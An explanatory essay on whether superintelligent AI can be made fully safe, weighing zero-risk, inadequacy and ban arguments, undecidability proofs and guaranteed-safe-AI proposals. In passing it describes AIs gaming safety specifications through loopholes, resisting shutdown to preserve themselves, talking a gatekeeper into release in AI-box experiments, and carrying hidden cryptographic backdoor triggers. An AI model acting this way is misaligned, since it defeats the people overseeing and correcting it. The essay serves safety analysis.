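# The argument that a superintelligent AI can never be made fully safe, and what a non-zero risk of catastrophe implies for policy

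## The claim and the three things it can mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system is known to exist, though leading AI companies say they are trying to build one. Researchers disagree about whether its builders could make it safe. Some writers think a risk of catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably large and irreversible loss) would remain whatever precautions the builders took, and some of them conclude that nobody should ever build it.

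Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued at length in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", never AI that is 100 percent safe. He considers anything less than complete safety insufficient where extinction is possible, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety". He kept both claims in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

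The thesis concerns what Yampolskiy calls the control problem, which is how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He concentrates on the hardest version, a superintelligence that rewrites itself to become more capable, because a solution there would also cover the easier cases. He argues that limits identified in many fields count against a solution. People cannot reliably predict the choices of a system smarter than they are, or fully understand an accurate explanation of those choices. They can trust a proof or a program only up to a point, because the checking may contain errors. Human values conflict and change, so programmers have no fixed target. Software has bugs, hardware malfunctions and outsiders break in. Yampolskiy concludes that even a successful effort would produce only a "probabilistically safe system".

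That conclusion is fairly weak. A probabilistically safe system could carry a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe or a one-in-a-trillion risk, and the limits on Yampolskiy's list do not determine which. He goes much further in a publisher's statement about his 2024 book, which appeared on the science news site SciTechDaily as *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024). There he asserts that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, had already objected to claims of that kind in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. Such a claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample would refute it.

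Losing control also differs from suffering a catastrophe. Yampolskiy illustrates the kinds of control with a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car obeys an order to stop at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without being told to, on the assumption that a workout would be beneficial. He argues that no arrangement offers both control and safety, because people who give orders may give foolish or malevolent ones, and people who hand over decisions are no longer in charge. But he concedes that people could lose control without facing an existential risk, and compares them to babies in their parents' care. An argument that nobody can control a superintelligence therefore doesn't establish how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

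### Three claims

Writers on the subject often run together three claims that call for different evidence:

- The zero-risk claim: no one can bring the residual risk of a superintelligence, meaning the risk that remains after its builders have applied every safety measure, down to zero.
- The inadequacy claim: no one can bring that residual risk low enough to be acceptable.
- The policy claim: any probability of catastrophe above zero is enough to forbid building a superintelligence.

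An ordinary road bridge shows how the three claims differ. Its engineers allow for heavier traffic and stronger winds than they expect, and inspectors look for cracks. A flaw in the steel may still escape the inspectors, or an unforeseen load may cause a collapse. The zero-risk claim is therefore true of the bridge, as it is of every aircraft and elevator. Whether the bridge is too dangerous to use is a separate question, which depends on how large the remaining risk is and what people gain by crossing. The zero-risk claim also doesn't imply that governments should forbid any bridge with some chance of collapse, since that rule would forbid all bridges.

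For superintelligence, too, the zero-risk claim leads to a ban only with a further premise. That premise could be that the remaining risk would be large, or that zero is the only acceptable risk when the possible loss is as great as extinction. Yampolskiy supplies the second premise when he calls anything short of complete safety insufficient. The inadequacy claim then follows directly from the zero-risk claim. Better safety engineering could change the mind of a supporter who relies on the first premise, but no engineering result could satisfy one who demands a probability of exactly zero.

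### Expected loss, chance and ignorance

Safety engineers have a routine for risks they cannot eliminate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers might justify the safety of their systems, applies it to language models. A model acquires some knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons because its training data are too vast for developers to filter it all out. Developers therefore use human feedback to train the model not to give harmful answers, then add another round of safety training because some harmful requests still succeed. Human feedback also creates a new risk by making models more inclined to flatter their users. Finally, a "risk owner" either accepts the remaining risk or has it reduced further.

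That decision requires some measure of the risk. The simplest is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of 8,000 lives. An improbable but extremely harmful outcome, known as a tail risk, can therefore deserve more attention than a likely but minor accident. But this expected loss is finite, so benefits such as lives the technology might save could in principle outweigh it. Every probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss only if extinction counts as an infinite loss.

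A probability can describe either chance or ignorance. Before a fair coin toss, "50 percent" describes a chance in the world. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is fixed, and "50 percent" describes only the ignorance of people who have not looked. Statisticians call the first aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Much of the risk from superintelligence resembles the coin under the hand. Whether a given training method produces a system with harmless goals may already be a fact about the method, but nobody knows it. Research can reduce this ignorance, which may raise or lower the probability.

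Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose work helped found modern deep learning, offers a way to reason about such a risk in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. His notion of catastrophe is broader than extinction and includes severe damage to human rights and democracy. He asks experts for four probabilities, on the assumption that governments make no relevant change to regulation:

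- P_A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- P_B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- P_C: given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- P_D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defenses will still prevent a catastrophe.

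The risk is then approximately

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C occurs, if the two are independent. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for P_A, P_B, P_C and P_D, the product is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2, or 4.4 percent. It is zero only if P_A is zero, P_B and P_C are both zero, or P_D is exactly one, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify any of those values. The product can still be very small. Bengio says that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much.

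Since nobody knows the four values, Bengio recommends averaging the product over a distribution of them, such as one from a poll of experts. Such an average gives great weight to the worse possibilities. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in ten should estimate it at about 5 percent, almost all of it from the one-in-ten case. A reassuring calculation about a safeguard therefore does little to lower the average while there is serious doubt about the calculation itself.

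### What might set superintelligence apart

Anyone who accepts the risk from bridges but not from superintelligence has to name a relevant difference between them. The most common answer is that a failure of superintelligence would be irreversible. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers corrected the faults, but nobody could do this after human extinction. Yampolskiy expects humanity to have several attempts at the easier control problems and only one at the hardest. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his remarks in a podcast episode into separate premises, including a contrast with cybersecurity, where victims can recover from mistakes.

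Yudkowsky also stresses that there is no second attempt. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asks his audience to accept only that things will go badly on the "first really serious, really critical try". He does not think the problem is impossible to solve. In another remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he says he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving it if we had 200 years to work and no penalty for failing.

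A chance to try again after a failure matters more if the system works against its safeguards. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, a capable AI pursuing a goal might search for weaknesses. Bengio describes how this could happen in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Developers give an AI a main goal G and a safety specification S, which is presumably written in ordinary language and therefore only approximate. If the AI can easily achieve G within every reading of S, no problem arises. If G and S conflict, the AI is likely to find a reading of S that satisfies its wording but defeats its purpose, much as corporate lawyers find loopholes in a statute. Legislators can patch the statute afterwards, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch S against a superintelligence. He adds that a system with a goal of self-preservation would resist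 being turned off.

Unlike a bridge, an AI system can also become more capable after it has been inspected. Yampolskiy proposes a trade-off between capability and control. People can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program down to its source code, but the more generally capable a system is, the less anyone can predict or verify it. In a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 233 Roman Yampolskiy Transcript* (2026), he compares lasting control to a perpetual motion machine, saying it would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails however advanced AI becomes. If a system modifies itself, any assurance its developers obtained for an earlier version may also no longer hold.

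These features affect the size of the risk, so they support the inadequacy claim. They add nothing to the zero-risk claim, which is already true of even a bridge, which has none of them. How strongly they support the inadequacy claim depends on matters still in dispute. If capability rises gradually, developers may learn from dangerous but survivable failures; Bengio himself writes in the FAQ that slow enough growth would give society a chance to adapt. If developers can give a system goals that do not conflict with its safeguards, the comparison with an adversary is much weaker.

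### Who holds which claim

Yampolskiy has defended all three at different times. He comes closest to the policy claim in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), an essay with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt. They write that with stakes so high it is unacceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence" in control. They also believe the risk is enormous, comparing it to a revolver with "a live round in almost every chamber". A reader who shares that belief doesn't need the policy claim, because a risk that large would fail any ordinary standard of safety. In the publisher's statement of 2024, Yampolskiy is milder in places. He recommends minimizing the risk while maximizing the benefits, and says that AI can become safer in proportion to the effort people make, although the same statement opposes developing AI without proof that people can control it. By September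 2026 he was telling the podcast The Great Simplification that a pause would not be enough and that the ban on general superintelligence must be permanent. According to *Don't Build Gods*, the podcast's notes to that interview, he still favors narrow AI tools for specific problems.

Bengio's standard is less strict than zero risk. In the FAQ, he argues that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves to be taken seriously because the harm could be so great. In the 2024 essay, he asks for special attention to extinction risks, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal", which is a very demanding target but not zero. The only systems he would restrict access to are superhuman ones that are "not demonstrably safe", and he insists on weighing the advantages of every choice against its drawbacks.

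Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even the tiniest probability decisive. Bengio replies that the probabilities here are not tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He adds that ordinary decision theory can recommend precaution even when the losses are finite. His case for caution rests on present ignorance, which he expects research to reduce. Goldman (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, quotes him as saying that his own new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin".

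Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reject the argument from a non-zero risk outright. On the book's website, their answer to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* begins with "No". They doubt that such a proof is possible even in principle, because any proof about a machine is a proof about a model of the machine. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program cannot alter a memory cell it has no permission to write to. But an attacker can alter the cell anyway by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. Yudkowsky and Soares add that demanding proof would probably not be worth it, and that they approve of society taking justified risks.

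They object that this risk is nowhere near justified. They argue that disaster is the default outcome of building a superintelligence with present knowledge, not a tail risk. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares imagines engineers who invite passengers aboard an airplane without landing gear and promise an 80 percent chance of building the gear in flight. The passengers have good reason to refuse even if they don't demand perfect safety.

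*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a conditional version of the inadequacy claim. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". The forecast would no longer apply after a large enough advance in understanding, whereas Yampolskiy's ban has no such exception. The forecast also assumes that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that a system with the wrong goals would be lethal. None of these assumptions follows from the impossibility of a safety proof, so the forecast needs separate evidence.

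Campaigners for a legal ban tend to argue in the same way. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, calls for a worldwide prohibition in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a ban is needed because no technical solution is in sight. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, accepts that AI can be dangerous and needs regulation, as aviation and nuclear energy did, but rejects the takeover scenario as unrealistic. It also considers the dangers that a ban might leave in place. An AI that could help design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against it, and the reply questions whether fear of the virus justifies giving up the vaccine.

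## Proofs that no general test for safety can exist

Some supporters of the zero-risk claim, including Yampolskiy, try to prove it mathematically. They draw mainly on computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer at all. Its central theorems, which date from the 1930s to the 1950s, are well established, but people disagree about how much they imply about an AI system that someone might actually build.

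### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs halt, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. Other cases are much harder to judge. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted since the eighteenth century, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, but nobody can establish this by watching it run.

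The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. The mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. If someone had a perfect halting checker, they could use it to write a program called Contrary. Programs are text, so Contrary can take another program's text as its input. It uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If the checker returns "halts", Contrary loops forever, and if the checker returns "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it makes either answer false, so the checker cannot be perfect.

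Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every input. The term applies to the problem as a whole, so individual cases can still be easy, as with the program that counts to ten.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what outputs a program gives for what inputs. By Rice's theorem, all such properties are undecidable. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it accepts exactly one password, or for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike.

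### The proof that harm is undecidable

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies these ideas to AI safety. It assumes conditions that strongly favor the engineers, including a precise definition of harm. It models a superintelligence as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain R, a guard program must block it whenever running it on D would harm people, and let it run otherwise. The guard therefore needs a function Harm(R, D) that always returns the right answer without letting R affect the world.

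They prove that no such function exists, by the following steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, once T has finished, carries out a procedure that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. A perfect Harm function, applied to HaltHarm, would therefore reveal whether T halts on I.
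5. Since T and I could be anything, the function would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

If T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, a perfect harm-checker would have to settle the conjecture.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A more cautious checker could block every program it cannot prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this checker because it requires that every harmless program be allowed to run.

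The containment proof also relies on assumptions to get from programs in general to a superintelligence. It assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program it receives as data, and that its programming language contains a command that harms humans. The proof concludes that containment is impossible to compute. But a program could be able to run any other program and still never issue the harmful command. Anyone who read its code could see that it was harmless, whatever it was running. The conclusion requires a system that runs arbitrary computations and lets the results determine whether it does harm. Whether a superintelligence would work that way depends on its design.

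Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" problem to illustrate how hard the checking would be in practice. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before it halts, among all machines with the same number of internal states. In 2016 nobody could be sure which five-state machine this was, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if five-state machines were already too hard to check, a superintelligence would surely be harder. Their comparison is weaker now, because in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that the five-state busy beaver is the leading candidate, which two researchers had found in 1989. The general problem is still undecidable, and the collaborators solved the five-state case with separate arguments for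 particular families of machines and, in a few cases, for single machines.

### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

The proof attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have even verified an operating system. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

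CSER also challenges the assumption about universal machines. Turing observed that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but nobody infers from this that people are unpredictable in principle. People have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. Engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and it might still surpass humans at the tasks humans routinely face.

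Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they doubt that a system under such restrictions could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgment about usefulness that no theorem supports.

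CSER's reply is limited because developers do not select a modern AI model for being easy to analyze. They choose a training process, which adjusts an enormous collection of numbers, and find out afterwards what the resulting model does. The theorem does not rule out a proof about such a model, since it is still a particular program. But CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences in practice, and calls this "a great potential source of risk".

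Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to containment. The theorem covers what a program does, and Fox argues that safety also depends on how the program does it. He imagines a program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then behaves exactly like a harmless program. The two programs always give the same outputs, but anyone who could watch the first one's memory would learn the secret. If containment means that no secret leaks by any route, it depends on more than outputs, and Rice's theorem does not settle whether a test for it exists. Speed can matter too. An autonomous bus heading for a cliff may have one second to choose a path, and a program that reaches the right decision too late is not a moral driver.

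Fox's point removes one argument for undecidability but doesn't show that a test exists. He grants that harm is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. He also notes that properties of how a program works can be undecidable. One example is the property of having an even number of characters and halting on every input. Anyone can pad a program to an even length, so a test for this property would solve the halting problem.

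Fox suspects that containment is undecidable anyway. He cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI over text chat and, in three of five cases, persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him. Those experiments are evidence that containment can fail, but they have no bearing on whether an algorithm could identify the systems for which it would fail.

### Building from proven parts

If no test works on every finished system, developers could restrict themselves to systems that come with a proof of safety. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe how in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They define safety using a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the function returns "true" for the model's output on every possible input. No algorithm can determine, for every model,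 whether it is aligned. But developers can start with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They can then generate an endless list of systems that are safe by construction.

The method requires systems that always halt, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A standard neural network always halts, since it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and developers could in principle check them all. At 100 bits there are already more than 10^30, so Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a harmless reply that the judge has approved. The combined system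 then satisfies the judge on every input, even if nobody understands the network inside it.

Loops can break this guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates a signal to stop, and an AI agent runs the model repeatedly, using each output to decide what to do next. Nothing ensures that the agent will finish. A judge that approves each output separately also hasn't approved the whole course of action. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

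A system that always halts can still be misaligned. Halting makes it possible to check whether its output is safe, but the check is only as reliable as the judge, the procedure that evaluates the output. A judge that looks for a forbidden word is easy to write, but one that decides whether a plan will turn out badly in ten years would need to predict the plan's effects. If it wrongly predicts that a harmful plan is safe, the filter will release it. Replacing rejected outputs with harmless replies also makes the system less useful.

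Every physical computer has finite memory, so exhaustive search can in principle answer any question about its behavior. Melo and colleagues reply that this is little help to an engineer. One megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states, and a machine that could check them all would have to be vastly larger than the one it was checking. The practical obstacle is how long checking takes.

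### Hard to verify and hard to find

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions for which a "no" has a short proof. "Is this system safe on every input?" is typically such a question, because a single harmful input proves that the answer is "no". The hardest problems in the class are called coNP-complete. No known method solves every case of a coNP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

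Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying that an advanced AI is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Yao calls a policy, a rule that maps inputs to outputs, perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output. The proof converts any logical formula with true-or-false variables into a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and harmfully on inputs that make it false. This policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is a tautology, meaning it is true for every combination of values. Recognizing tautologies is coNP-complete, and a fast, perfect safety verifier could recognize all of them quickly.

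The theorem assumes an AI architecture flexible enough to represent any such formula and a verifier that must handle all of them, so it does not show that any particular policy is hard to verify. The formula "A or not A" is obviously a tautology, and it remains one however many other variables we add. A developer who is free to choose the policy can choose one with a short proof.

Like Bengio, Yao expects a capable AI with the wrong goals to look for gaps in its safeguards, and defends the focus on the worst case for that reason. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but the theorem is about the hardest policy a verifier might have to check, which matters only if something has made the deployed policy hard to check. A saboteur could do this, and perhaps so could a sufficiently capable AI that wrote its own successor. One way is to include a trigger that fires only on an input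 whose cryptographic fingerprint matches a stored value, because nobody knows a practical way to find such an input. Yao uses a related construction, but its trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so a few random trials would expose it.

Yao claims that verification stays hard even if society tolerates a small error rate, such as the one in a billion that Yao expects people to demand of powerful systems. But the proof applies only to tolerances below 2^-m, where m is the number of true-or-false variables in the policy. Such a policy has 2^m inputs, so a single harmful input produces an error of 2^-m, and a tolerance below that allows no errors. With 20 variables, the proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion, but there are only about a million inputs, and a computer can try every one. With 100 variables, the proof covers only tolerances smaller than one in 10^30, so one in a billion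 is far too large for it to apply.

Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero among all the possible settings of a neural network's parameters. A set of measure zero has no volume, so parameters chosen at random would have zero probability of producing a safe policy. But developers find parameters through training, which repeatedly adjusts them in a direction that reduces the measured error. Training might therefore find a safe policy, or come close enough to one, even if such policies were extremely rare, just as a ball released at the rim of a bowl settles at the lowest point even though that point has no area.

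Yao tries to block this reply with a theorem that training will almost surely miss the safe policies. But he assumes as axioms that the set of safe policies is extremely thin and that training paths avoid thin sets, which is most of what needed proving. Yao also claims, on the basis of an informal argument, that making a system more capable generally works against its safety.

The proof that safe networks have measure zero also appears to fail. Yao calls a network safe if its safety margin is at least some fixed amount, and states that this margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. A network with more than the required margin would then stay safe under any small enough adjustment, so it is surrounded by a region of safe networks with nonzero volume. The argument that extends the result to policies with a small tolerated error is also mistaken, because it treats the policies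 that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true.

A simulation in the same paper is also evidence against the claim that safe policies form a set of measure zero. Yao generated 50,000 policies at random, and 0.372 percent of them, or about 186, had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1 percent. If the set had measure zero, random sampling would almost surely have found none.

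### A truthful system and a trick question

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use "safe" in a quite different sense: a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may reply "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI.

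In the simplest version of the proof, the system, A, judges whether programs halt. Consider a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A answers "halts", G loops forever. Otherwise G halts at once. The answer "halts" would be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G therefore halts. Anyone who trusts A can prove this way that G halts, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. They also show a comparable limit for systems that state probabilities, where the probabilities need only match the actual frequencies.

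The theorem depends on a very demanding definition of AGI. A system fails to qualify if there is any puzzle it cannot solve, even one constructed around that system. The same kind of puzzle can be constructed for people. An honest witness who is asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" has to stay silent, because both "yes" and "no" would be false. Onlookers can then see that the correct answer was "no", but nobody would conclude from this that the witness was less intelligent than the onlookers.

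Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, under which a system could have all three properties, may be good enough in practice. Their definition of safety, never making a false claim, also has little to do with catastrophe. A system that meets it could still give a terrorist accurate instructions, and replying "don't know" to a puzzle about itself hurts nobody.

### Finite machines and machines that change themselves

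Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to rule out the ways around the impossibility proofs that earlier writers left open. He treats safety as a property of a program's outputs for given inputs, and an AGI as a system that can run any program and rewrite itself without limit. If the range of inputs is unlimited, Rice's theorem makes safety undecidable.

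For finite machines, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He concedes that exhaustive search would show whether one fixed finite system is safe, but shows that the search can be impractically long in the worst case. He gives the example of chess, which has roughly 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine.

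Builders, however, need a guarantee only for the machine they build. Similarly, a chess player who cannot analyze the whole game can still prove a checkmate in three moves from a particular position. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-improving AI might turn itself into almost any configuration, so a guarantee for one configuration is not enough. His case against Melo and colleagues' method therefore depends on what he can prove about self-modification.

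He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next step will change the program's safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because keeping the same status under the rule is a property of what a program computes. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behavior can be permanently certified, and that such systems are no longer general.

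The theorem covers only rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and developers could choose a rule that never does this. For example, a fixed update mechanism might install a new version only if it came with a proof, which a simple program could check, that it met the safety specification. If the first version met the specification, so would all its successors, however much their behavior changed. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. They would certainly block some safe improvements that lacked a proof, but he has not shown that the remaining improvements would be too few to produce a superintelligence.

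His conclusion also goes further than the theorem, because he claims that nobody can determine whether the next version will be safe even if they know the present version is. In his illustration, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the rule removes every output except possibly one. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore knows that the next will not be. The undecidability came from programs whose present status was unknown. Other rules do make the next step undecidable for a program already known to be safe. For example, a rule might have the new version run an arbitrary computation and do harm if it ever finishes, but a developer worried about safety would have no reason to adopt that rule.

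Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar argument about supervision. He reasons that an AGI checking another AGI must be as general as the system it checks, so somebody must verify the supervisor too. That would hold if the supervisor had to work out unaided whether the other system was safe. The argument is less convincing if the supervised system has to supply a proof that it is safe, since checking a proof usually takes far less ability than finding one.

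### What the proofs establish about checking

A program can be unlikely to cause harm even if nobody can prove it safe. Suppose someone altered the Goldbach program to do something terrible on finding an exception to the conjecture. Nobody could certify that it would stay harmless forever. But mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to about four quintillion, and a computer testing a billion even numbers per second would need some 60 years to cover that range. At that speed, the program is certain to do no harm for decades, and most mathematicians would bet that it never will. By contrast, a program that launches an attack as soon as it starts is dangerous, but undecidability doesn't arise because anyone can read what the program will do. Gumbau Mezquita writes that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

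The theorems rule out a procedure that could take any finished system and always judge correctly whether it is safe. Every real checker must sometimes be wrong, sometimes fail to reach a verdict, or work only on a limited class of systems. More computing power will not remove this limit for programs in general, and even for finite systems, an exhaustive check can require more computation than anyone could conceivably perform.

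This matters most for systems that nobody designed to be checkable. The developers of a large trained network that writes and runs its own code can't be sure that a short proof of its safety exists, or that they could find one. If someone has deliberately hidden a dangerous behavior in the network, the developers may have no practical way to discover it by inspection. The proofs therefore lend some support to the inadequacy claim where developers build a system first and look for guarantees afterwards.

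A regulator could refuse any system for which a checker returns no verdict, so that developers could build only systems that a checker can handle. These theorems don't rule out a superintelligence of that kind, but nobody has yet shown how to build one.

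## What a safety argument for one particular system can establish

Developers who have settled on one system need a sound argument about that system, not a test that works for every program. Some researchers hope to provide that argument as a mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a family of such approaches. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

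### A model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that searches for a proof that the AI meets the specification in the modeled world. If a complete proof isn't feasible, the verifier may still establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

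For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the roads, the weather, the car's sensors and the behavior of other drivers. Without it, a proof could cover only the computer's commands, such as "brake" or "turn left", and not whether they cause a crash, which depends on what is on the road. The specification might be a ranked list of rules, with avoiding collisions above staying in the lane. During the drive, a monitor would check that conditions still matched the model, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not.

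Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend the idea to hardware. They build on "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Powerful chips would run only such code. DNA synthesis machines and drones would likewise not operate without a proof of safety, which would block a terrorist group with a brilliant AI at every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

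This works even if nobody understands or trusts the AI. Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" that stands between the AI and the world. The AI must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets it through only if the proof is valid. The proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. Undecidability doesn't undermine the scheme, because the gatekeeper rejects any solution that arrives without a proof.

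### Where each part can fail

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. They cannot do the same for the world economy or for the people who talk to a chatbot, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the models and human experts could audit them. Human behavior is especially hard to model, since a model that predicted it accurately would itself be a kind of general AI. They therefore propose a model that includes everything a person might do, without predicting what the person will do, and a verifier that has to show the AI is safe in every case.

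A model of this kind can be vague without being wrong. If it specifies only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees, and the temperature never reaches 50, then anything engineers prove from the model about overheating will hold for the machine. But vagueness also limits what they can prove. If the model allows a pedestrian to leap in front of a car at any moment, engineers can prove the car safe only if it stays parked.

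Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible. The most feared scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. This argument gives limited reassurance, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge may also take a form that no human can audit.

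The specification raises a different problem. Engineers routinely write formal rules for keeping a robot from colliding with things, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover a chatbot's advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. A developer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require reading the AI's beliefs. Developers usually turn to a proxy, something measurable that normally goes along with harm. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Much like the corporate lawyers in Bengio's comparison, an AI that searches hard for the best plan the proxy allows will tend to find harmful plans that the proxy fails to flag. The proof would still be valid in those cases because it covers only the proxy.

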